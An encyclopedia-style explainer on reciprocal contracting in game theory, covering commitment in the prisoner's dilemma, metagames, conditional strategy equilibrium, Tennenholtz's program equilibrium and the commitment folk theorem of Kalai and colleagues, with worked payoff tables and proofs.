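# Reciprocal Contracting Between Programs: What Players Gain by Conditioning on Each Other's Contracts

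## Binding promises in one-shot games, and why conditional ones can contradict each other

Reciprocal contracting is a subject in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. In a reciprocal contracting game, each player submits a contract instead of choosing an action directly. A contract is anything that fixes the player's action as a function of what the other player submits. It may be a signed document, instructions to a lawyer, a pricing rule that a shop prints in the newspaper, or a computer program that takes the other player's program as its input. The default game is the ordinary game the players would play if nobody could write contracts.

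The central finding is that contracts whose terms depend on each other can produce cooperation in a single meeting that would otherwise need a long relationship. How much cooperation is possible depends heavily on what a contract may refer to, and on whether it can hold its owner to a punishment the owner would rather not carry out.

### The prisoner's dilemma and some definitions

The standard example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose, once and without seeing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or defect. Each cell below lists the first player's payoff, then the second player's.

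| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **First defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player gets more by defecting, whether the other cooperates (4 rather than 3) or defects (1 rather than 0). So both defect and get 1, although both would prefer the 3 they would get if both cooperated. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) recounts, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation persuaded two colleagues to play a game of this form a hundred times in 1950. They wanted to know whether real people would reach what is now called a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game.

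Players may also randomise. A mixed strategy is a probability distribution over one player's own actions, and two players who mix do so independently. A correlated strategy is a probability distribution over pairs of actions, so one player's action can be correlated with the other's. For example, if both players watch the same coin, the first can cooperate and the second defect on heads, and they can swap roles on tails. Each of these two outcomes occurs half the time, and the other two never occur. Independent mixing cannot produce this, because if each player sometimes cooperates and sometimes defects, all four outcomes must occur. The coin does not help in this game, because it gives each player an average payoff of 2 while mutual cooperation gives each 3, but in some games taking turns is the best that two players can do.

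A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff to which the opponent can hold a player who responds as well as possible:

$$v_i=\min_{\sigma_{-i}}\;\max_{\sigma_i}\;u_i(\sigma_i,\sigma_{-i})$$

where $u_i$ is player $i$'s expected payoff, $\sigma_i$ is that player's mixed strategy and $\sigma_{-i}$ is the opponent's. In the prisoner's dilemma the opponent does the most harm by defecting, the best reply is to defect as well, and the minmax payoff is 1. A pair of payoffs is feasible if some correlated strategy yields it on average, and individually rational if it gives every player at least the minmax payoff. The pairs that pass both tests here fill a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (3⅔, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 3⅔). The lopsided corners come from letting one player exploit the other two times in three and cooperating the rest of the time, which leaves the exploited player with exactly 1.

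If two players play the same game repeatedly and care enough about later rounds, any feasible, individually rational payoff can be their average payoff in some equilibrium. This result is called the folk theorem. Each player keeps to an agreed pattern of play as long as the other does, and if one deviates, the other responds with the minmax action against them. A one-shot game has no later rounds, so the threat of punishment has to come from something else.

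### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. In his example, a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who wants it for $16,000. Insisting on the lower price is unconvincing, since the seller knows the buyer would pay more. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than $16,000, and forfeits $5,000 if he does. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house. Schelling later recalled, in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, that he got the idea in graduate school from reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, without having read the book.

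Schelling listed several weaknesses of this tactic. It works only if the seller knows about the bet. The seller may also find the third party and pay a modest sum to release the buyer, which restores the original bargaining situation. If both sides can bind themselves, the first to do so wins, but if each commits before learning of the other's commitment, they lock themselves into incompatible positions and there is no sale.

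In the prisoner's dilemma, an unconditional commitment achieves nothing. If one player commits to cooperating, the other does best by defecting, for a payoff of 4. Committing to defect changes nothing, since defection was already expected. To give the other player a reason to cooperate, a promise has to be conditional, committing the player who makes it to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect otherwise.

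To secure cooperation, a player who moves second must be able to commit to a response rule, not merely see the first player's move. David Hume had already explained why with the example of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart. Each would gain from the other's help, but the farmer whose corn ripens first has no reason to return the help once he has received it. His neighbour foresees this and doesn't help him. In the numbers above, a second mover who sees cooperation still prefers the 4 from defecting to the 3 from cooperating. If he could bind himself to imitate the first mover, the first mover would face a choice between 3 and 1 and would cooperate. Schelling concluded that when the two must move at the same moment, both need to be able to make enforceable promises.

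### When the promises refer to each other's actions

If each player in the prisoner's dilemma promises to match the other's action, both promises are kept whether both players cooperate or both defect, so the promises don't determine which outcome occurs. If one player promises to match and the other promises to do the opposite, no pair of actions keeps both promises, because the first promise requires the actions to be the same and the second requires them to differ.

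*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) gives a commercial version. Two retailers each advertise an item at $500 and promise to undercut any competitor's price by $50. If the first charges $p$ and the second charges $q$, the advertisements require $p = q - 50$ and $q = p - 50$. Substituting one into the other gives $p = p - 100$, which no price satisfies. Either shop could honour its advertisement against a rival with a fixed price, so the contradiction comes from combining the two rules. Conditional prices can also benefit sellers, because clauses that promise to match a competitor's price can make the monopoly price the best choice for every seller.

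Something close to the undercutting case happened on Amazon in 2011. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), one seller of a textbook about flies set its price at 99.83% of a rival's, while the rival charged 127% of the first seller's price. If the first seller's price is $p$, the two rules together require $p = 0.9983 \times 1.27\,p \approx 1.268\,p$, which is true only when $p$ is zero. Real sellers adjust in turn rather than all at once, so the contradiction made the price rise by about 27% per round of adjustments, and on April 18 it stood at $23,698,655.93.

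In all these cases, a promise about actions is a function from the other player's action to one's own. An outcome has to be a fixed point of the two functions, meaning a pair of actions in which each is the prescribed response to the other. There may be one fixed point, several, or none.

### Howard's hierarchy and the rule for disagreements

Nigel Howard was probably the first to study such conditional strategies systematically, in his 1971 book *Paradoxes of Rationality*. He avoided the contradictions by building the promises in layers, which he called metagames. The bottom layer is the prisoner's dilemma itself. One level up, the first player still chooses a plain action, but the second player chooses one of four response rules: always cooperate, always defect, imitate, or do the opposite. This is Hume's problem again, and in the only equilibrium each player still gets 1.

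At the next level the first player chooses a response to each of the second player's four rules. This allows a cooperative equilibrium in which the second player picks "imitate" and the first picks "cooperate against imitate, defect against the other three". The first player then cooperates, the second imitates that, and both get 3. If the second player switches to "always defect", the first defects and the second gets 1. If the second player switches to either of the other two rules, the second cooperates while the first defects, and the second gets 0. The first player can't gain by switching either, since defecting against an imitator yields 1. No circle can arise, because each rule refers only to rules from the level below.

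The number of possible rules grows quickly with each level. The first player has 16 at this level, and the second player has 65,536 one level further up. Howard proved a theorem that makes it unnecessary to analyze every level. As Ille (2013) explains in *The Theory of Conflict Analysis*, an outcome is stable for a player in some metagame unless that player has an action that secures something strictly better whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma, only mutual cooperation and mutual defection are stable for both players. In the other two outcomes, the exploited player gets 0 but can secure 1 by defecting. The test closely resembles individual rationality, and in this game it selects the same cells as the folk theorem for repeated play.

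Whether metagame theory tells a player what to do was disputed from early on. Robinson (1975), in *Critique and comment. Prisoner's Dilemma*, objected that it leaves the paradox unsolved, and Howard (1976), in *Prisoner's dilemma*, presented his solution as descriptive rather than normative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also raises the questions of how the players decide which level they are on, who gets to be the imitator, and why either should expect the other to follow a response rule when ignoring it gives a higher payoff. The last question seems the most damaging, because a metagame lists rules that players might adopt but doesn't bind them to the rule they choose. Schelling's buyer needed the bet to provide that kind of commitment.

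*Conditional strategy equilibrium* (Bastianello and Ismail, 2021) instead keeps the promises about actions and adds a procedure for the cases where they fail. Each player submits, perhaps to a computer or a trusted third party, a function from the other's action to their own. If the functions have a single fixed point, the players get that outcome. If there are several and one is at least as good for everybody as all the rest, they get that one, so two promises to match the other's action produce cooperation. Any other case is a disagreement, which in the basic model gives every player the worst payoff in the game. Alternatively, the players could share an understanding that they toss a coin, or they could receive the average payoff over the disputed outcomes.

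With this addition, two promises to match form an equilibrium of the prisoner's dilemma. A player who switches to the opposite rule causes a disagreement and gets 0 under the basic rule. Under the averaging rule, all four cells are in dispute, so the player gets their average of 2, which is still less than 3. Bastianello and Ismail prove a folk theorem for two players. Under the basic rule, conditional promises can sustain any pair of actions that gives each player at least what they could guarantee alone.

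However, the results may depend too much on the procedure. With four or more players and the worst payoff for disagreements, every combination of actions becomes an equilibrium outcome, including ones that give some player less than they could secure alone. This happens because the promises can be arranged so that any player who changes their promise alone causes a disagreement, and the penalty deters them from doing so. Bastianello and Ismail therefore use a stricter kind of equilibrium that also withstands joint deviations by groups.

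### Conditioning on the contract

The later models share the simpler idea that a contract responds to the other player's contract, never to the action that contract produces. Kalai and colleagues illustrate this with the newspaper advertisements. Each advertisement contains a posted price and a rule that turns the rival's posted price into a selling price. If both shops post $500 and promise to sell for $50 less than the rival's posted price, both sell at $450. This removes the circularity because the posted prices are fixed in print before either selling price is calculated. The newspaper or some legal authority must reject any advertisement that leaves the selling price undetermined against some permitted rival advertisement.

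This also explains how one player can react to another when they move simultaneously. The players submit their contracts at the same time, and each action is then computed from both finished contracts. Moshe Tennenholtz's programs, which take each other's source text as input, depend on this order, as do the device spaces of Kalai and colleagues.

### Enforced and credible punishment

A contract that rewards cooperation must also punish a player who deviates, and the punishment may hurt the punisher too. Schelling used games like the following one, whose numbers are invented, to illustrate deterrence. North can hold back or encroach on East's territory. If North holds back, North gets 2 and East gets 3. If North encroaches, East can give way, which gives North 3 and East 1, or fight, which leaves both with 0.

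Once North has encroached, East gives way because that gives it 1, while fighting gives it 0. North can predict this, so it encroaches. If East can submit a contract that automatically fights any encroachment, North gets 0 from encroaching and 2 from holding back, so it holds back. The fight is an enforced punishment, meaning one that the contract carries out even though it hurts the punisher. A credible punishment is one that is in the punisher's own interest once the deviation has happened. Meeting defection with defection in the prisoner's dilemma is credible because it gives the punisher 1 instead of 0, so the prisoner's dilemma is a poor guide to games in which punishing hurts the punisher.

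Nash equilibrium does not distinguish credible threats from empty ones. "North holds back, and East would fight" is a Nash equilibrium because North cannot gain by encroaching and East never has to fight. Reinhard Selten's stricter subgame-perfect equilibrium (1975) requires the players' strategies to be best replies at every point the game could reach, even those it never does, so it rules this pair out. The minmax payoff also leaves out what the punisher loses by punishing. North's minmax payoff is 2, but East can hold North to it only by being ready to fight. If East can use only credible punishments, North gets 3.

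Schelling noticed a further difficulty with punishments that hurt both sides. Once a threat has failed to deter, it has no purpose, and both parties would like to undo the commitment behind it. A player who expects to be able to undo it has less reason to fear the punishment for deviating. An enforced punishment therefore deters only if the two players cannot agree to cancel the contract after a deviation.

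## Programs that compare their source text

A contract must be able to inspect another contract to respond to it. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), Tennenholtz made this possible by having each player submit a computer program. A program is both a set of instructions and a file that any program, including itself, can read and compare with other files. Tennenholtz takes this idea from John von Neumann's 1945 draft report on the EDVAC, an early computer.

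Each player writes a program in an agreed language. A computer runs all the programs, which can refer to each other's text, and each program outputs a mixed strategy. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each decide whether to open some private disk space to public use. Both would rather both share than neither share, but each would most like to use the other's space while keeping their own closed, so the default game is a prisoner's dilemma.

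A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which each player chooses a program. No player can gain by changing only their own program.

### The matching program

Suppose both players submit the same program, which cooperates if the two programs are identical and defects otherwise. The computer compares the two files character by character and doesn't try to work out what either program would do. The files match, so both players cooperate and get 3.

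If one player submits a different program, the two files no longer match, so the other player's program defects regardless of what the new program contains. The deviating player's payoff then depends only on the action the new program produces.

| Deviator submits | Deviator's payoff | Other player's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 4 |
| Always defect | 1 | 1 |
| Cooperate with probability ½ | ½ | 2½ |
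| The matching program with one extra space | 1 | 1 |

A deviator who cooperates with probability $q$ gets $1-q$, which is at most 1. Each player gets 3 from mutual cooperation, so neither gains by deviating, and two copies of the matching program form a program equilibrium in which both players cooperate.

Since defection is a credible punishment in this game, cooperation is the only action the program enforces against its owner's interest. Once the two files have matched, either player would get 4 instead of 3 by defecting, but the program has already fixed the action.

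Mutual defection is still an equilibrium. If both players submit "always defect", each gets 1, and neither can gain by submitting a different program, because the other defects regardless. The matching program therefore allows cooperation but doesn't guarantee it, and the players still have to settle on the same text beforehand.

### Why every program has to stop

Tennenholtz's programming language is very small. A program can store a mixed strategy under a name, test whether two things are equal, choose between two branches, and play a mixed strategy. The language has no loops and no command for running another program, so a program runs from top to bottom and stops at the first command to play that it reaches. A valid program has such a command on every branch.

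This matters because a program that never stops never produces an action. Without an action there is no payoff, so the choice of programs is no longer a well-defined game. This could easily happen in a richer language, where two programs that each begin by running the other would never finish. For such languages, Tennenholtz therefore requires that a program reach a command to play no matter what the other players submit. Anyone who submits a program that fails this requirement gets a very bad payoff and everyone else a very good one, so nobody gains by submitting one.

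A restricted language also avoids a logical problem with the idea of players who see each other's strategies. The philosopher David Gauthier had argued that a rational person would adopt a visible disposition to cooperate with people who share it and defect against everyone else. Wärneryd (2009), in *Observable Strategies*, objects that Gauthier considers only this disposition and plain defection, and leaves out others, such as cooperating with people who have either one. Once these are allowed, the original two are incomplete because they don't specify how to treat people with the new dispositions, and completing them creates still more dispositions.

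Wärneryd proves that this process has no end. Suppose there were a set $S$ containing every possible strategy, where a strategy assigns an action to each strategy the opponent might have:

$$S=\{\,s \mid s: S\to A\,\}$$

Here $A$ is the set of actions, with at least two members. We can define a strategy $s'$ that responds to each $s$ in $S$ with a different action from the one $s$ takes against itself. Then $s'$ differs from each $s$ in its response to $s$, so it is not in $S$, which was supposed to contain every strategy. Hence no game can let players observe each other's strategies perfectly and also respond to them in every conceivable way.

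The contradiction does not arise for programs because not every response rule can be written as a program. In Tennenholtz's language, a program in a two-player game can only test whether its opponent's text is the same as its own. That test is not enough to implement $s'$, which must defect against "always cooperate" and cooperate against "always defect". In a richer language, a player could write a program that runs the opponent's program against itself and then does the opposite. But given its own text as input, that program would run itself on itself forever, so the halting requirement excludes it.

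### The general program and the theorem

The same method works for any number of players and any finite game. Suppose the players want to play some agreed combination of mixed strategies. They all submit one text, which stores each player's agreed strategy and, for each player who might deviate, the strategies with which the others hold that player to the minmax payoff. With more than two players, the minmax payoff is the lowest to which the others can hold a player by mixing independently. The two-player version, in simplified notation, is:

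```
agreed[1]    = player 1's agreed strategy
agreed[2]    = player 2's agreed strategy
punish[1][2] = player 2's minmax strategy against player 1
punish[2][1] = player 1's minmax strategy against player 2

if I am not player 1 and player 1's text differs from mine:
    play punish[1][me] and stop
if I am not player 2 and player 2's text differs from mine:
    play punish[2][me] and stop
play agreed[me]
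```

Each program receives its player's identity as input, so identical texts can produce different actions. With $n$ players, the text stores $n^2$ mixed strategies and runs one test per player. If several players deviate, it has the others punish the deviator who comes first in the list. The theorem concerns only deviations by one player, so this choice doesn't affect it.

Tennenholtz's theorem is that the payoffs of program equilibria are exactly those that the players can reach with independent mixed strategies and that give each player at least the minmax payoff. The first half of the proof shows that all such payoffs are possible. Let $\sigma^*$ be the agreed combination, with $u_i(\sigma^*)\ge v_i$ for every player $i$. If everyone submits the common text, all the tests find a match and the players play $\sigma^*$. If player $i$ alone submits a different text, every other player's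 program finds the mismatch and plays its part of $m^i$, the minmax combination against $i$. The deviator's payoff is then at most

$$\max_{\sigma_i} u_i(\sigma_i, m^i)=v_i\le u_i(\sigma^*),$$

so the deviation doesn't pay.

The second half, which Tennenholtz does not spell out, is that no program equilibrium gives player $i$ less than the minmax payoff $v_i$. Whatever the original programs are, player $i$ can switch to a text that matches nobody else's. The other programs can detect only that the text is different, so they respond with the same mixed strategies whatever else it contains. Player $i$ can therefore work out those strategies in advance and write a text that plays the best reply to them. By the definition of the minmax payoff, this yields at least $v_i$. If player $i$ was getting less than that, the switch is profitable, so the original programs were not an equilibrium.

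The theorem places no condition on the punisher's payoff. In the earlier game between North and East, both can submit the same text, under which North holds back and East fights if North's text is different. This is a program equilibrium, but it depends on East's program enforcing the punishment, since East would rather give way once North had encroached.

The theorem has a limit, which comes from Tennenholtz's definition of feasible payoffs. Each player submits one program for certain, and the programs randomise independently of each other. He therefore counts a payoff as feasible only if independent mixed strategies produce it, and leaves random choice among programs for later study. In the prisoner's dilemma used here, this restriction costs nothing. If the first player cooperates with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, their expected payoffs are

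$$u_1=1-p+3q,\qquad u_2=1-q+3p.$$

As $p$ and $q$ vary between 0 and 1, these formulas cover every feasible pair of payoffs, including those that would otherwise require a shared coin. For example, $p=1$ and $q=\tfrac13$ give the lopsided corner at (1, 3⅔). In many other games, players who mix independently cannot reach some of the payoffs available to players who can correlate their actions. The commitment devices of Kalai and colleagues make those payoffs reachable. In practice, a computer that stores probabilities to $k$ binary digits can match the intended ones only to within $2^{-k}$.

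### Earlier versions

The matching program is about twenty years older than Tennenholtz's paper. J. V. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, described a program that cooperates with exact copies of itself and defects against everything else. (He is not Nigel Howard, who devised metagames.) Just before the paper went to press, J. V. Howard learned that R. P. McAfee had independently found the same result in an unpublished 1984 article, *Effective Computability in Economic Decisions*. According to *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* (LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2014), McAfee wrote his version as a formula in recursion theory, the mathematical study of what can be computed, while J. V. Howard wrote his in the programming language BASIC.

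Tennenholtz's language has a built-in term, MY PROGRAM, that refers to the program's own text. J. V. Howard's programs have no such term, so they need another way to recognise copies of themselves. A program can't simply store its complete text, because the stored copy would be only a part of the whole. Howard instead writes a set of instructions and follows it with the same instructions in quotation marks. The program checks that the first part of the opponent's text is the same as the quoted passage, and that the rest is the passage again in quotation marks. If both checks succeed, the opponent's text is identical to the program's own. The BASIC version has 18 lines of instructions, then the same 18 lines stored as data, and a final line that marks the end.

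To show the advantage of such a program, Howard imagined a tournament in which each entrant plays every other entrant once. His payoffs differ slightly from those used here, and each player gets 2 when both cooperate and 1 when both defect. Five entrants always defect and five use the self-recognising program. Each defector gets 1 in each of its nine games, for a total of 9. Each self-recogniser gets 2 from each of its four copies and 1 from each of the five defectors, for a total of 13. Howard also noticed that adding a few spaces to the program creates a new type that won't cooperate with the old one. Later models try to remove this fragility.

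The economist Ariel Rubinstein extended the idea beyond the prisoner's dilemma in the late 1990s. In a two-player game, self-recognising programs can sustain any pair of actions as long as each player has a single punishing action that leaves the other no better off than under the agreement. Tennenholtz extended the result to any number of players and allowed mixed strategies in both the agreement and the punishment. He also named the equilibrium and presented it as an exact form of the promise "I will cooperate if you will", which Nigel Howard and others had studied as a conditional move.

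### Is it still the prisoner's dilemma?

J. V. Howard wrote his program partly to clarify an argument that Anatol Rapoport made in 1966. Rapoport argued that two perfectly rational players in the same position will reason the same way and reach the same conclusion, so each can treat the choice as one between mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and should cooperate. The game theorist Ken Binmore strongly disagrees and calls this argument the "Symmetry Fallacy". In *Immanuel Kant and my mother*, the opening section of his chapter *Why all the fuss?* (2015), he describes the analysis of the prisoner's dilemma as trivial and tries to refute Rapoport's argument.

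The matching program draws partly on an idea from Binmore. J. V. Howard credits him with suggesting the study of players who have their Gödel numbers, which encode their complete programs, written on their foreheads. LaVictoire and colleagues point out that in 1987 Binmore considered players exchanging such numbers before play and still rejected cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma as irrational.

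The objection associated with him is that the matching program changes the game. In the prisoner's dilemma itself defecting always pays more, and no program can alter that. When players choose programs they have different options, and the comparison comes out differently. If they could submit only the matching program or "always defect", their payoffs would be:

| | Second submits matching program | Second submits "always defect" |
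|---|---|---|
| **First submits matching program** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **First submits "always defect"** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

In this game, "always defect" never earns a higher payoff than the matching program does, and it earns a lower one when the other player submits the matching program. A cooperative equilibrium here is therefore not evidence that cooperation is rational in the original game.

This is correct about the original game. Tennenholtz's theorem doesn't apply to two prisoners in separate cells who can neither read each other's plans nor bind themselves, and they should still expect defection. But the theorem uses ordinary Nash equilibrium, with no special idea of rationality, and applies it to the game in which players choose programs. Van der Hoek, Witteveen and Wooldridge, in their own *Program Equilibrium*, explain that a player in such a game selects a strategy by entering a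 program, whose behaviour may depend on what the others submit. If two companies hand their programs to a shared computer that lets each program read the other, they are playing this enlarged game. A company that analyzed only the original payoff table would submit "always defect" and get 1 against an opponent using the matching program, when it could have had 3.

A related objection is that two identical programs are one individual, so no game takes place between them. J. V. Howard answered that the programs could compare only the parts they use for the prisoner's dilemma and be completely different otherwise. One can even write two programs that cooperate with each other but don't recognise copies of themselves. The result also doesn't depend on the players caring about each other, as relatives might, because the matching program leaves the payoffs unchanged. If each player valued the other's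 payoff as much as their own, cooperating would be the better choice whatever the other did, and there would be no dilemma.

Players face the enlarged game only if what each one sees actually determines the other's action. Wärneryd doubts that this holds for people dealing with each other directly, because players who described their own strategies would have a reason to lie. Evolution is also unlikely to produce a reliable outward sign of cooperativeness, because individuals who showed the sign and then defected would do better than those who cooperated. In Tennenholtz's model a player cannot fake the sign, because the other program reads the same text that the computer runs.

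## The commitment devices of Kalai, Kalai, Lehrer and Samet

In *A commitment folk theorem*, Kalai and colleagues extend Tennenholtz's result to payoffs that require correlated actions, for every finite two-player game. Their model does not rely on source text, so a contract can be a lawyer, an advertisement or a program, as long as everybody knows in advance how it responds to each contract the other player might choose.

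### Device spaces

A commitment device picks its owner's action in response to the device the opponent chose. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be the sets of devices available to the two players, and let $S_1$ and $S_2$ be their actions in the default game. A device space consists of $D_1$, $D_2$ and a joint response function

$$R:D_1\times D_2\to S_1\times S_2,$$

which assigns a pair of actions to every pair of devices. If the players choose $d_1$ and $d_2$, they end up playing $R(d_1,d_2)$ and get the payoffs that the default game attaches to those actions. Choosing a device is therefore a move in an ordinary game, the commitment game, and one can look for its Nash equilibria in the usual way.

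The definition allows any function of this form. The two advertisements that each undercut the other by $50 don't determine a pair of actions, so they cannot belong to the same device space. Whoever lists the devices has to exclude such contradictions, which Tennenholtz did by restricting the language.

Devices differ from Tennenholtz's programs in two ways that matter for the theorem. A device always produces a single action, while a program may produce a mixed strategy. But players may choose their devices at random, while Tennenholtz considered only players who choose their programs without randomizing.

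### The option not to commit

A badly designed device space could trap its users. If every device available to one player gave the other control over her action, an equilibrium could leave her with less than she would get in the default game. Kalai and colleagues therefore concentrate on voluntary device spaces, in which each player can decline to commit. For every action $s$ in the default game, player $i$ must have a neutral device $n_i(s)$ that meets two conditions:

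- Unconditioned play: $n_i(s)$ plays $s$ against every device the opponent might choose.
- Private play: each of the opponent's devices responds in the same way to all of player $i$'s neutral devices.

The opponent's device can thus detect that a player has declined to commit, but not which action she is about to take, so her action stays secret, as it would in the default game.

The paper illustrates such a space with a divorce. Each spouse can cooperate (C) or be aggressive (A), with the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. Each can also hire a lawyer, and the lawyers know each other's types. A tough lawyer is always aggressive. A flexible lawyer cooperates with another flexible lawyer and is aggressive towards everyone else. A spouse who hires no lawyer uses one of the two neutral devices. The table shows the resulting actions and, in brackets, the payoffs used earlier.

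| | Second: flexible | Second: tough | Second: alone, C | Second: alone, A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **First: flexible** | C, C (3, 3) | A, A (1, 1) | A, C (4, 0) | A, A (1, 1) |
| **First: tough** | A, A (1, 1) | A, A (1, 1) | A, C (4, 0) | A, A (1, 1) |
| **First: alone, C** | C, A (0, 4) | C, A (0, 4) | C, C (3, 3) | C, A (0, 4) |
| **First: alone, A** | A, A (1, 1) | A, A (1, 1) | A, C (4, 0) | A, A (1, 1) |

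If both spouses hire flexible lawyers, each gets 3. A spouse who switches to a tough lawyer, or who goes alone and is aggressive, gets 1, and one who goes alone and cooperates gets 0. Hiring flexible lawyers is therefore an equilibrium. A flexible lawyer is also at least as good as any alternative whatever the other spouse does, as one can check by reading down each column.

Because play is private, the lawyer must treat a spouse who goes alone and cooperates exactly like one who goes alone and is aggressive. The lawyer is aggressive toward both, since leniency would give the other spouse a reason to go alone, be aggressive and collect 4.

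### Fight or relinquish

The divorcing couple both want a single pair of actions, which they can achieve through flexible lawyers. In the next game, no single pair is good for both players.

| | Second fights | Second relinquishes |
|---|---|---|
| **First fights** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **First relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

Fighting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does, so in the default game both fight and get 2, which is also the minmax payoff. None of the four cells gives both players more than 2. But if a fair coin decides which of them relinquishes, each gets 10 or 0 with equal probability, an average of 5. In a repeated game they could take turns instead. The feasible, individually rational payoffs form a triangle with corners at (2, 2), (8, 2) and (2, 8), and (5, 5) is the midpoint of its longest side.

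Players who mix independently fall well short of 5. Suppose each relinquishes with probability $p$. A player earns something only by fighting, and then gets 10 if the other relinquishes and 2 if not, so each player's expected payoff is

$$u(p)=(1-p)\bigl(10p+2(1-p)\bigr)=2+6p-8p^2.$$

The slope, $6-16p$, is zero at $p=\tfrac38$, where the payoff peaks at 3⅛. Even at this rate, both players fight 39% of the time, which loses most of the 10 available, and both relinquish 14% of the time, which loses all of it.

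Unequal probabilities don't help both players at once. If the first player relinquishes with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, their payoffs are $(1-p)(2+8q)$ and $(1-q)(2+8p)$. The product of these payoffs is $u(p)\,u(q)$, which is at most $(3\tfrac18)^2$, so if one player gets more than 3⅛, the other gets less. By Tennenholtz's theorem, no program equilibrium can give both players more than 3⅛.

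A shared random signal isn't enough by itself either. In Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately recommends to each player their part, and each player must want to follow the recommendation. A player told to relinquish would do better to fight, so the only correlated equilibrium of this game is that both fight. Aumann's players can't influence each other's actions once they have their recommendations, but in a commitment game, a player who changes devices can change what the opponent's device does, which makes punishment possible.

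### When the punishment has to be unpredictable

Kalai and colleagues illustrate a second difficulty with a variant of the game in which each player can fight in either of two styles. The trend setter does better if the styles differ, and the copier does better if they match.

| | Copier: style A | Copier: style B | Copier relinquishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend setter: style A** | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | 10, 0 |
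| **Trend setter: style B** | 3, 1 | 1, 3 | 10, 0 |
| **Trend setter relinquishes** | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 0 |

To hold the trend setter to his minmax payoff of 2, the copier must use the two styles equally often. If she settled on style A, a trend setter who knew this would choose B and get 3.

Devices don't randomise, but the copier can toss a coin to choose between a device that punishes with A and one that punishes with B. But the trend setter's device responds to the device it faces, so if the device space is rich enough, he can deviate to one that plays B against the first and A against the second. He then gets 3 from a punishment meant to leave him with 2. An agreement on (5, 5) would survive this, but one that gives him between 2 and 3 would not. Kalai and colleagues solve the problem by excluding such devices from their device space. They also mention other solutions, such as a device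 that punishes any opposing device designed to exploit the planned punishment.

They also give 3⅛ as the largest equal payoff that Tennenholtz's programs can sustain in this second game. That figure is exact for fight-or-relinquish, but in the second game the players can do slightly better by favouring particular styles. If the trend setter relinquishes with probability 0.41 and otherwise uses style A, while the copier relinquishes with probability 0.33 and otherwise uses style B, they get about 3.13 and 3.14, which is still far from 5.

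Fershtman, Judd and Kalai's 1991 folk theorem about delegating play to agents doesn't apply to this game. It covers only outcomes that improve on a Nash equilibrium in which nobody randomises, and this game has no such equilibrium.

### The theorem and its proof

The commitment folk theorem holds for any finite two-player game in which both players know the payoffs. For each such game, one voluntary device space is enough to give every individually rational correlated strategy an equilibrium with the same payoffs, so the players don't need a new set of devices for each agreement.

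The proof constructs the device space. A device is like a form with three entries:

1. a proposed correlated strategy $x_i$, or the symbol $\bot$, which means "no proposal";
2. a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1;
3. a fallback action $s_i$.

The first step is a rule for turning a number into a pair of actions. List all the pairs of actions in a fixed order, and let a correlated strategy $\gamma$ give them probabilities $\gamma_1,\gamma_2,\dots,\gamma_M$. Lay segments of these lengths end to end from 0 to 1. A number $r$ selects the segment it falls in, so

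$$f(\gamma,r)=\text{the first pair } j \text{ for which } \gamma_1+\dots+\gamma_j\ge r.$$

If $r$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each pair of actions comes up with the probability that $\gamma$ gives it.

The joint response function is then

$$R(d_1,d_2)=\begin{cases} f\bigl(x_1,\{r_1+r_2\}\bigr) & \text{if } x_1=x_2\neq\bot,\\[2pt] (s_1,s_2) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where the curly brackets mean the fractional part, so $\{0.7+0.6\}=0.3$. If the proposals match, the two numbers together pick the outcome. If they don't, or if nobody made a proposal, each player's fallback action takes effect.

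In fight-or-relinquish, suppose both players propose the strategy worth 5 each. If the result falls in the lower half of the interval, the first player fights and the second relinquishes. If it falls in the upper half, they do the reverse. If the players submit 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, so the first player fights and gets 10. The second would have preferred to submit 0.1, for a result of 0.8, but she had to choose her number without knowing his.

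Let $\gamma$ be any individually rational correlated strategy. Both players propose $\gamma$. Each draws a number uniformly from 0 to 1 and, separately, a fallback action from the minmax strategy against the other player. A player can deviate in three ways.

Suppose first that a player keeps the proposal but picks the number differently, say by always submitting a fixed $c$. The opponent's number is still uniform. Adding $c$ to it and dropping the whole part of the sum moves every point the same distance around a circle of circumference 1, so the result is also uniform. The pair of actions therefore still follows $\gamma$, and the player gains nothing. A random draw that combines both players' choices so that neither can bias it alone is called a jointly controlled lottery. The idea goes back to Aumann and Maschler's work on repeated games and to Manuel Blum's method for tossing a coin over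 the telephone.

Changing only the fallback action makes no difference, because the proposals still match and the fallbacks never take effect.

Finally, a player may submit a different proposal, or none. The opponent's fallback, drawn from the minmax strategy, then takes effect. The deviator cannot use the form to react to this fallback, so the punishment is random from his point of view. He gets at most his minmax payoff $v_i$, and $v_i\le u_i(\gamma)$ because $\gamma$ is individually rational. Mixing several deviations only averages their payoffs, so no deviation raises a player's payoff and the two devices form an equilibrium.

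The space is voluntary because the form $(\bot,0,s)$ always plays $s$, and the opponent's fallback is the same whatever $s$ is.

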